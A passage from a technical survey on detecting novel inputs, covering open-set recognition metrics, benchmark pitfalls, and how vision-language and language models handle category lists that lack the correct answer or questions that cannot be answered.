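The last row is close to the conditions of many benchmarks, which contain similar numbers of known and novel inputs. A detector that performs very well on those benchmarks can still produce mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. A catch rate of 80% is also optimistic for difficult cases. Li and colleagues measured an average catch rate of under 40% on ImageNet networks, and at that rate less than 7.5% of rejected inputs would be novel.

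The detector in the example is still useful. Of the 9,425 inputs it accepts, 20 are novel, or 0.2%, compared with 1% before filtering. Whether that reduction is worth 495 false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

For half of the rejected inputs to be novel at the same catch rate, the system could wrongly reject at most 0.8% of known inputs. Moving the threshold to reject fewer inputs would reduce false alarms but also let more novel inputs through, so meeting that limit at the same catch rate usually requires a better score.

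It is hard to tell from the total number of rejections whether any novel inputs are arriving. In the example, the system rejects 5.75% of inputs, and it would reject 5% if none were novel. But when the designer has set the threshold with 1,000 known inputs, the true rate of wrong rejections could easily be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%. Somebody has to look at a sample of the rejected inputs to find out whether any are novel.

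## Testing a rejection method before relying on it

A designer can estimate how well a detector will handle novel inputs by leaving some classes out of the training data and then testing the detector on them. The test takes little effort, but small mistakes in setting it up can make a detector look much better than it is.

### Holding out classes

1. Remove several whole classes from the training data. If some pictures of a class stay in, the class is still known.
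2. Sort the removed classes by how closely they resemble the remaining ones, and make sure that some are very close.
3. Train the network, choose the rejection score and set the threshold without using the removed classes.
4. Run the removed classes and new pictures of the known classes through the finished system. For each group of removed classes, report how many novel inputs the system accepts, along with how many known inputs it labels correctly.
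5. Repeat the test with other removed classes, because one selection may happen to be easy.

Some methods have settings that a designer can tune only with unfamiliar examples, which should come from a different source from the test examples. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise bird species or car and aircraft models, and tuned them using pictures from different collections as stand-ins for novel inputs.

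Testing with removed classes shows only how a method handles new classes, but real users send other things too. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes MonuMAI, a phone app that recognises four architectural styles. In over four years, its users have sent it pictures of things other than monuments, blurred and badly cropped photographs, buildings of little architectural interest, and monuments in styles it does not cover. Some users deliberately sent reflections or repeating patterns that set off false detections. A designer who has such records should test the method on each kind of input separately.

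### Measuring labels and rejections together

AUROC depends only on whether known inputs score higher than novel ones. As *OpenworldAUC* (2025) points out, it ignores whether the system then gives the known inputs the right labels. Dhamija and colleagues therefore adapted a pair of rates from face recognition. For a threshold $\theta$,

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the right label and a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

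$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{novel inputs with a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all novel inputs}}$$

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false positive rate (FPR) for every threshold. The CCR at an FPR of 10% is the curve's value at the threshold that accepts 10% of novel inputs. At the lowest threshold the system accepts everything, so the CCR equals its closed-set accuracy, the share of known inputs it labels correctly when it cannot reject any.

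The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen known input gets the right label and also scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, so it cannot exceed the closed-set accuracy.

A third measure, operational open-set accuracy, uses a single threshold $\theta^*$ chosen beforehand on other data. If known and novel inputs count equally, it is

$$\text{OOSA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{CCR}(\theta^*) + 1 - \text{FPR}(\theta^*)\right]$$

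Rabinowitz and colleagues made this their main measure because an engineer likewise has to predict a system's accuracy before deploying it.

Suppose a test with 20 known and 10 novel inputs gives these scores:

| Inputs | Score | Number with the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 18 known | 90 or more | 16 |
| 8 novel | 60 to 80 | |
| 1 known | 50 | 0 |
| 1 known | 30 | 1 |
| 2 novel | 10 | |

The known input scores higher in 184 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUROC looks good at 0.92. In 162 of the 200, the known input both scores higher and has the right label, so the area under the OSCR curve is 0.81, which also looks good because it is close to the 0.85 limit set by the closed-set accuracy.

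But suppose the engineer had already set the threshold at 45 because it accepted 95% of an earlier sample of known inputs. In the test, the system accepts 19 of the 20 known inputs and labels 16 correctly, for a CCR of 80%. It also accepts eight of the ten novel inputs, so it rejects only 20% of them. Its operational accuracy is (0.80 + 0.20)/2, or 50%, the same as that of a system that rejects every input.

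A threshold of 85 would have given 90%. The score is therefore fine, but the rule for setting the threshold is poor, because it accepts far too many unknown inputs in order to keep the last few known ones. An engineer who changes the threshold after seeing this result needs new held-out classes to test the new threshold.

*GHOST* (2025) warns that the area under the OSCR curve has many of the same problems as AUROC, since it also combines all thresholds. The paper also measures the false positive rate when the CCR is 95% of the closed-set accuracy. In the example, that means a CCR of at least 80.75%, which requires lowering the threshold to 30, where the false positive rate is 80%.

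Real detectors show the same gap between overall scores and performance at a chosen threshold. In one test in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026), the maximum logit had the best AUROC and the best area under the OSCR curve. Yet at the threshold that kept 95% of known signals, it accepted 90.67% of unseen ones, compared with 70.89% for the paper's own method.

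Even a false positive rate can overstate how well a method works if the tester picks the threshold from the test scores. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) reports two rates for this reason. One uses a threshold that keeps exactly 90% of the known test signals, and the other uses a threshold fixed earlier on known validation data. If new equipment lowers every score, the fixed threshold may reject far more known signals than planned, and a threshold chosen on the test data would hide this.

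### Accuracy on the known classes

Much of the reported progress on open-set tests came simply from better classifiers. *Open-Set Recognition*, by Vaze, Han and colleagues, compared an ordinary network with two versions of ARPL on the field's standard small datasets. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the novel ones was 0.95. Differences between the datasets may explain part of this correlation, since an easy dataset can raise both numbers. But the pattern also appeared on ImageNet alone, with a correlation of 0.88 for novel classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among ResNets, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

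Vaze and colleagues then trained the ordinary network for longer, with more varied alterations of the training pictures and slightly softened labels, and used the maximum logit as the score. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 novel classes, the AUROC rose from the published baseline of 0.577 to 0.830. The stronger version of ARPL, with similar improvements, reached 0.825. A fair test therefore compares a new method with an ordinary classifier trained just as carefully.

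Vaze and colleagues' explanation is that better classifiers tend to be better calibrated. For example, when a well-calibrated classifier's confidence is 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes and guarantees nothing about novel ones.

The correlation also fails in some comparisons. In earlier work on 56 versions of one network, detection first rose with accuracy and then fell, and Wang and colleagues found an inverse relation across training methods on large collections. High accuracy is a reasonable goal, but a designer still has to test rejection separately.

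### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

In one standard small test, a network learns to recognise aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks and must then reject pictures of bees, porcupines and babies. Vaze and colleagues object that it is unclear what the network should have learned about classes from only four of them, and that it may simply respond to low-level differences between the pictures. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore includes one collection made up only of kinds of bird, one of kinds of car and one of kinds of aircraft.

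For birds, the benchmark has 100 known species and 100 novel ones. People had labelled every picture for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues measured how similar any two species are by comparing how often each attribute appears in them. They then divided the novel species into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard ones, with the hard ones sharing the most attributes with a known species. They report results for the medium and hard species together as "hard".

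The benchmark also has an ImageNet test, which treats the usual 1,000 classes as known and takes two sets of 1,000 novel classes from a larger version of ImageNet. It measures how similar a novel class is to the known ones by counting the steps to each of them in ImageNet's tree of categories and adding up the counts. One weakness of this measure is that a novel class almost identical to one known class but far from the other 999 would count as distant, even though a network is likely to get it wrong.

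How close the novel classes were to the known ones mattered much more than how many there were. Switching from the easy ImageNet classes to the hard ones lowered the AUROC by 5 to 6 percentage points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

### Novelty in seven steps

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues graded novelty more finely in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), using the biological classification of 10,000 species in the iNat2021 collection. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. They measured a novel species' distance as the number of levels up the classification to the first group it shares with a known species. A species one step away is a new member of a known genus. A species five or more steps away is outside the group the networks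 were trained on (birds or insects), and one seven steps away is a plant or fungus.

Novelty one step away was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Lang and colleagues call the confident mislabelling of such close relatives the familiarity trap. AUROC generally rose with distance but fell between six and seven steps. The researchers suggest that plants looked familiar because they often appear in the background of photographs of birds and insects.

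Which score worked best also depended on the distance. The maximum logit did best from one to six steps, but disagreement among five separately trained networks did better at seven. The distance to the nearest training example came last at both extremes. A designer who compares scores only on distant inputs may therefore choose the wrong score for nearer ones.

Lang and colleagues also slightly reduced this problem by training networks to tell species apart while discouraging features that reveal broader groups such as the genus or family. This raised the one-step AUROC from 0.680 to 0.699 for birds and from 0.753 to 0.766 for insects, but made detection of more distant novelty worse. When they strengthened this training, rejection of near species kept improving for a while as closed-set accuracy fell, another exception to the correlation that Vaze and colleagues reported.

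### Outlier exposure at scale

In the cross-evaluation by Wang and colleagues, outlier exposure was clearly the best training method on the small tests. With the maximum logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC over ten OOD and open-set tests from 0.925 to 0.966. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it mostly did worse than ordinary training. The known unknowns there came from Places, a collection of scenes, or from YFCC15M, a large collection of varied photographs:

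| Novel classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure with Places | Outlier exposure with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, easy | 0.883 | 0.792 | 0.752 |
| Birds, hard | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.703 |
| Cars, easy | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.840 |
| Cars, hard | 0.822 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Aircraft, easy | 0.907 | 0.884 | 0.742 |
| Aircraft, hard | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.666 |
| ImageNet, easy | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
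| ImageNet, hard | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of known unknowns. In the small tests, the pictures most similar to the novel inputs were often among the known unknowns, so the network had already seen pictures much like the ones it was supposed to detect. This was much less common in the large tests. The researchers also measured the distance between the known unknowns and the novel inputs directly, and found that detection got worse as the distance grew.

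Van den Bergh and colleagues object that a mismatch in the data cannot be the whole explanation, since an extra class avoided magnitude collapse with the same known unknowns. Their known unknowns were too similar to the known classes, whereas those of Wang and colleagues were too different from the novel inputs. Outlier exposure has to avoid both problems, which is difficult for near novelty because there may be hardly any examples that resemble the novel inputs but not the known classes.

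### The most recent results

Bahavan and colleagues' results on the benchmark's birds, cars and aircraft date from October 2026. Their best AUROC on hard birds was 0.726, compared with 0.684 for ordinary training in the same experiments. Little of this gain came from their own addition, which adjusts how much to soften each training label. It raised the best existing method's AUROC from 0.722 to 0.726, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs. The best AUROC was 0.816 on hard cars and 0.780 on hard aircraft.

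All of these are below the ordinary-training column in the table, but the networks started from different pretraining and had lower closed-set accuracy, about 77% on birds compared with 86% for Vaze and colleagues. The gap therefore does not show that the methods are worse, and methods cannot be ranked by comparing numbers from different papers, even on the same test.

Barkley and colleagues report 0.865 on the hard ImageNet classes, much higher than the 0.751 in the table, but they used only 200 known classes, and their network may have been pretrained on the novel ones.

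### New classes in a new style

A detector can do well on a test without responding to the class of the novel images if those images all differ in style from the known ones. Wang and colleagues measured the strongest activation in successive parts of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. The early layers responded to new CIFAR-10 classes much as they did to known ones, and differences appeared only in later layers. House numbers from another dataset produced different activations even in the early layers, which respond mainly to edges and textures.

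They therefore tested style and class separately. To change only the style, they used ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the maximum logit separated these from normal ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.867. For photographs of new classes, the AUROC was only 0.803 and 0.751. Artistic renditions of known classes thus tended to score as more novel than photographs of new classes.

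A simple check is to add examples of known classes in the new style to the test set. If the detector rejects paintings of known animals as often as paintings of unknown ones, its high AUROC came from detecting the style.

Such a test also needs a rule for what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, under which a decision is correct if the system accepts an input and labels it correctly, or rejects an input it would have labelled wrongly. Rejecting a painting of a cat is therefore a mistake if the network would have labelled it a cat.

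### Pretraining that included the "unknown" classes

A class is hardly novel if the network learned it during pretraining. In the ImageNet experiments by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer did not follow the general relation between accuracy and rejection. Its pretraining data had included labeled examples of the supposedly unseen classes.

Tests that use images of birds, cars and aircraft have the same problem, because networks for these tasks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues pretrained on pictures of places instead. Lang and colleagues trained from scratch, because they would have had to remove 269 classes of wild animals that might overlap with their own before pretraining on ImageNet.

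Training a network from scratch keeps the held-out classes out of its training data, but the test may then understate what a system built on a pretrained network can do. A designer who plans to deploy a pretrained network should test that network. If its pretraining data are public, the designer can search them for the held-out classes. Otherwise, the safest novel inputs are things that did not exist when the data were collected, such as vehicles that went on sale later.

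### Inputs altered to look familiar

Testing with held-out classes shows how a system handles accidental novelty, but someone can also deliberately alter a novel input to get it accepted. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) used full knowledge of the network to make small changes to pictures. These changes could almost completely reverse the familiarity ranking, so that novel pictures scored higher than known ones.

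The attack worked when it altered only the novel pictures. When known pictures were altered in the same way, their scores also rose and the ranking stayed mostly the same. A tester who alters every picture could therefore wrongly conclude that a detector is robust. The experiments covered only one small network and one collection of pictures, but the results agree with what Nguyen and colleagues found with fooling images. A system that people have a reason to deceive needs a separate test for such attacks.

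### The learnability theorems

No selection of held-out classes can cover every possible kind of novelty. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends work from 2022, ask when a detector trained only on known inputs can be reliable at all. Let $D$ be an environment, meaning a particular distribution of known and novel inputs, and let $R_D(h)$ be the error rate of a rule $h$ there. An algorithm $A$ learns from a sample $S$ of $n$ known inputs. Detection is learnable if, for every environment under consideration,

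$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S))\right] - \inf_{h} R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In other words, with enough known examples, the algorithm must come as close as we like to the best available rule, wherever the novel inputs turn out to be.

A small example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose inputs have a single feature, known inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of all inputs are novel. In environment A, the novel inputs lie between 20 and 30, so the best rule accepts everything from 0 to 10 and makes no mistakes. In environment B, they lie between 8 and 9, so the best rule rejects that range. It wrongly rejects a tenth of the known inputs, which gives an error rate of 5%.

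The known inputs are identical in both environments, so the algorithm learns the same rule in both. If it rejects a share $r$ of inputs between 8 and 9, its error exceeds the best possible by $5r$ percentage points in A and by $45(1 - r)$ points in B. The best compromise is $r = 0.9$, which leaves an excess of 4.5 points in each environment. More training data cannot reduce this excess.

Fang and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable. Roughly, when the share of novel inputs is not known in advance, a single rule must be able to do as well as possible on both known and novel inputs. Environment B violates this condition because a rule can accept every known input or reject every novel one, but not both. Fang and colleagues use the condition to prove that detection is not learnable in several general settings.

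They also note that some of these settings may not arise in practice. For instance, the example above no longer applies if novel inputs never overlap with known ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition by letting the amount of data needed depend on the environment, and show that several of the negative results then become positive. The relaxed definition does not help in the example, where no amount of data is enough.

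Although the theorems don't give a particular detector's failure rate, they imply that any promise about novel inputs depends on an assumption about what those inputs are like. A test report should state that assumption. A test with held-out species can support the claim that "the system accepts 30% of unfamiliar species from genera it was trained on," but not the broader claim that "the system catches 70% of novel inputs."

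## Language and vision-language models, whose categories are named in a prompt

Most of the classifiers described so far have their classes built into the network's last layer, so adding a class means collecting labelled examples and training again. Many newer systems take their classes as words instead. A user types a list of names, and the model sorts pictures or texts under them without further training. Researchers call many of these models "open-vocabulary" because the list can contain any words, but an input that fits none of the listed names can still be a problem.

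*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that vision-language models still have a closed list of categories. Training fixes the list for an ordinary classifier, while the prompt fixes it for a vision-language model. If the prompt doesn't include "dog", the model still gives an image of a dog one of the listed names.

### Matching a picture to a list of names

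A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from huge numbers of pictures with captions. It turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into another embedding of the same length. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding $e$ with the embedding $t_k$ of each name on the list and picks the most similar:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \cos(e, t_k)$$

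The embeddings of the names serve the same function as the class weights in an ordinary classifier, and a softmax can likewise turn the similarities into percentages. CLIP first multiplies the similarities by about 100, so small differences between them can produce large differences in the percentages.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.24 to "cat", 0.20 to "truck" and 0.19 to "aeroplane". The scores are then 24, 20 and 19, and "cat" gets a probability of 97.6%. If the user adds "dog" to the list and its similarity is 0.28, "dog" gets 98% and "cat" falls below 2%. This is easier than correcting an ordinary classifier, but the user has to know in advance that the photographs will include dogs.

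Miller and colleagues tested six such classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They classified every picture twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the correct one. Every label in the second round was therefore wrong, and they checked whether the models' confidence could be used to identify these errors.

The score only weakly separated correct labels from labels given to pictures whose correct name was missing from the prompt. At the threshold that kept 95% of the correct labels from the first round, between 42% and 54% of all accepted labels came from the second round, where the correct names were missing. This threshold accepted labels for about 69% of the missing-name pictures with CLIP and 53% with LanguageBind, the best of the six models. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted labels correct kept at most 11% of the correct ones.

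The softmax percentage worked better than the raw similarity, with an AUROC of 0.797 versus 0.722 for CLIP. The opposite held for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where the maximum logit beat the softmax percentage, so the best score for one kind of model may not be the best for the other.

The test is hard because removing one name from ImageNet's list often leaves the names of similar things. If one dog breed is removed, a picture of that breed could still be matched to more than a hundred others. The removed classes were also ordinary things that very probably appeared in the models' training data. The results therefore show what happens when the list is incomplete, rather than when an image shows something that no training caption mentioned.

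### Adding names for everything else

An obvious remedy is to add names that stand for "unknown" and reject any picture whose best match is one of them. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl". They also tried random embeddings, which are vectors drawn directly from a bell curve rather than computed from words. The curve has the same average and spread as the embeddings of the real names.

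| Model | Added to the list | Accuracy with the correct name listed | Missing-name pictures that still got a listed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 62.1% | 100% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 57.3% | 70% |
| ImageBind | Nothing | 76.8% | 100% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 68.4% | 46% |
| SigLIP | Nothing | 75.7% | 100% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 69.0% | 52% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random embeddings | 21.1% | 5% |
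| CoCa | Nothing | 63.4% | 100% |
| CoCa | 2,500 random embeddings | 63.4% | 99.7% |

It is surprising that nonsense words work at all. With ImageBind, they caught more than half of the pictures whose category name was missing from the list, but they lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. If all mistakes count equally and the system uses no other threshold, adding them reduces the total number of mistakes only when more than about 13% of inputs belong to categories missing from the list.

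In some models, the random words mostly matched pictures that already had low confidence scores, so a confidence threshold would have rejected many of them anyway. Some strings also worked much better than others. "Awy" was unusually effective with ImageBind, and Miller and colleagues leave the explanation to later research.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, responded even less predictably. Most of the seven open-vocabulary detectors in the study already had a "background" entry for objects outside the list, but they still produced 20 to 300 wrong detections per picture when the correct names were missing. Adding 100 random embeddings cut these errors by about three quarters in OV-DETR and hardly affected its normal performance. In another detector, Detic, the same addition removed all the errors but also reduced correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

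A user could instead try to list every noun in the dictionary. Miller and colleagues gradually lengthened the ImageNet list with real class names that were related to the existing ones, but not too closely. As the list grew, accuracy and the detection of objects whose names were missing both got worse. Each extra name is one more thing a known object can resemble, so a complete list would make known objects easier to misclassify.

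### Lists with no correct option

A language model instead reads the list of categories as part of its prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Unless the software restricts its output, it doesn't have to use a name from the list. It can write "none of these" even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. Several recent experiments measure how often models do this.

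Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and removed the correct one. They let the models reason before answering and told them to abstain if no option was valid. To separate ignorance from a failure to reject the list, they also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run:

| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Picked a wrong option after its removal | The same, on questions it had always solved |
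|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

GPT-5 could solve these problems reliably, yet in one case out of ten it chose an answer that its own working should have ruled out (last column).

The prompt also stated a scoring rule of +4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 20%. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 changes that threshold to 11% or 33%, so a model that accounted for the penalty should have abstained more often as it rose. However, abstention rates barely changed, and for GPT-5-mini they were 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2%.

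Written instructions to abstain had a much larger effect than numerical penalties. When the prompt gave only the penalties, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had always solved. Telling it explicitly to abstain if no listed option was valid reduced this to 9.1%. Telling models to abstain when uncertain was less reliable, and raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of wrong choices from 41.1% to 48.2%. This is probably because a model that has solved the problem can be quite certain of its answer without noticing that it isn't listed.

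Mathematics is probably the easy case, because a wrong number is plainly wrong. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, though it answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly. Kim and Jung warn against a direct comparison, since these questions had fewer options and different content. But in most real lists of categories, as in history or law questions, some options are partly right.

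### How the format changes the rate

The way a prompt allows for "none" can matter as much as the choice of model. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, asked questions about long passages and removed the answers to two questions in every group of five. They then compared three formats. The first printed "none of these" among the options, and the second mentioned the possibility only in the instructions. The third also mentioned it only in the instructions, but pooled the options of all five questions into one list, from which the model had to match an answer to each question. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model answered anyway:

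| Model | "None" printed as an option | "None" in the instructions | Pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 30% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 78% | 99% |

Qwen3-32B almost never wrote "none" for the pooled list, although it was allowed to. Accuracy did not predict how often a model answered unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were equally accurate on the answerable questions in the pooled test, but one answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and the other 70%.

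Printing the option also raised the share of answerable questions that Gemini 3.6 Flash declined from 14% to 27%. The same trade-off appeared with CLIP's nonsense words, and a designer has to measure both sides of it.

These models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, so they might do better with more reasoning. The subject also matters. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 17% of the unanswerable questions about passages in the pooled format, but 54% of those about medical images.

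### Pictures and absent answers

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. An early benchmark, *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), helps separate its causes by testing questions where the correct option is missing, where all the options belong to another question, or where the question doesn't fit the picture. A model scored only if it answered the normal version correctly and declined the unsolvable one.

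Without any hint that it could decline to answer, GPT-4V scored 49.0% when only the correct option was missing and 61.2% when all the options were irrelevant. Its accuracy on the corresponding normal questions was 80.0% and 75.8%, so it lost 31 and 15 points. This resembles the difference between near and far novelty, since a list containing something close to the right answer is harder to reject than a list of irrelevant options.

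Adding "None of the above" helped some of these models and harmed others. It raised LLaVA-1.5's score on missing options from 0.6% to 38.8%, but lowered the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. All the models in that study are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to current models. But the later experiments on wording support the finding that the same prompt can have opposite effects on two models.

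Fine distinctions between categories remain especially difficult for small models. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) used "none of the above" as the only correct choice in a test on bird species and dog breeds. When the other options left out the class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options.

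### When models use "other" too much

Forced choice is only half of the problem, because a model can also hide real categories under a residual one. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had four language models sort Bengali social media comments into seven topics and "Other". The instructions told the models to use "Other" whenever the topic was unclear. People labelled 500 of the same comments under the same instructions:

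| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| National | 96 | 47 | 51 | 27 | 191 |
| Technology | 20 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25 |

Grok must have put at least 150 comments under "Other" that people had assigned to a topic. ChatGPT and Grok each labelled only two comments "Technology", so a reader relying on their labels would think that hardly anyone had discussed technology. Claude made the opposite error, assigning a topic to at least 122 comments that people had labelled "Other".

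Pramanik and colleagues blame the instruction to fall back on "Other". That may well be part of the cause, but they did not run a version without it, and Claude followed the same instruction with the opposite result. The instruction also gives the same label to unclear comments whose topic is on the list and clear comments whose topic is missing from it. A designer who wants to find missing categories later should label these two cases separately. The people themselves put 58% of comments in "Other", so the list was a poor one for those comments.

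Which inputs count as "other" also depends on labelling rules that a label's name does not reveal. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compares Jev, a model that classifies from label names, with the trained classifiers of earlier papers. Jev did worse on 34 test sets, and for 18 of them the main cause was a rule that the human labellers had followed but the name did not state. For example, Jev gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to 85 posts, while the labellers had given it to 150. Labels such as "vague" and "neutral" failed for the same reason. Writing the labellers' rule into the prompt, with an example or two, is therefore a sensible first fix.

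Even the wording of the last option can matter. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an old model, on questions where the last of five options was correct. The model chose that option 16.7% of the time when it was worded "Something else" and 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above". With eleven options, the model did about equally badly with both wordings.

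### Requests outside a system's scope

Customer-service systems match each message to a list of intents, such as "cancel an order", but some messages are out of scope, meaning they match no intent on the list. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that language models detected these messages more reliably when a first step had shortened the list. This is consistent with the results on pooled options and on CLIP's longer lists. However, the first step may remove the correct intent, making a known request look new.

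In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) run an ordinary classifier on every message and use a language model trained for the task to decide only the cases where the classifier is uncertain. This saves a lot of computing. But the classifier may confidently mislabel a novel request that closely resembles a known intent, in which case the request never reaches the language model.

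### Questions that have no answer

A model may also need to decline to answer when the prompt has no list of categories. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some are about facts that nobody knows or that changed after the model's training. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave out necessary information or don't make clear what the user wants. In one example, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

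Another language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its classifications matched human judgments in 88% of a checked sample. The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

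Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason step by step made them abstain less. Two such models abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution but often fail to say so.

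The tested models date from the time of GPT-4o and o1, and later evidence is more mixed. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested models that judge from a picture how far a task has progressed, and found that asking for explicit reasoning made most of them much better at recognising pictures that did not belong to the task. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when the mismatch can be found in the input, but hurts when training has rewarded the model for always reaching an answer. Nobody has yet tested this directly across both kinds of task.

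### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified part of the mechanism that determines whether a language model answers a question. The paper studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they computed how often it was active on the unknown names and subtracted how often it was active on the known ones:

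$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Reversing the subtraction finds features for known names. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the feature for which it was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. A feature for known names was active for the real song "Yellow Submarine", and its counterpart for unknown names was active for an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

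They then changed the features to see whether the answers would change too. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and even questions about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The changes were also large, around twice the size of the model's normal activations at that point.

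In a 2025 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, and then asked the same about Michael Jordan. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features that respond to familiar names and topics suppress it. Jordan's name activates these suppressing features and the model answers "basketball", whereas Batkin's name leaves the "can't answer" features active and the model replies with an apology. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

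The same circuit explains a natural mistake. When asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated the familiarity features, which weakened the "can't answer" group even though the model lacked the requested information. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

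The circuit is probably one part of a larger mechanism, and the researchers are careful not to claim more. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of their interventions needed unusually large changes.

### A missing fact is not a missing category

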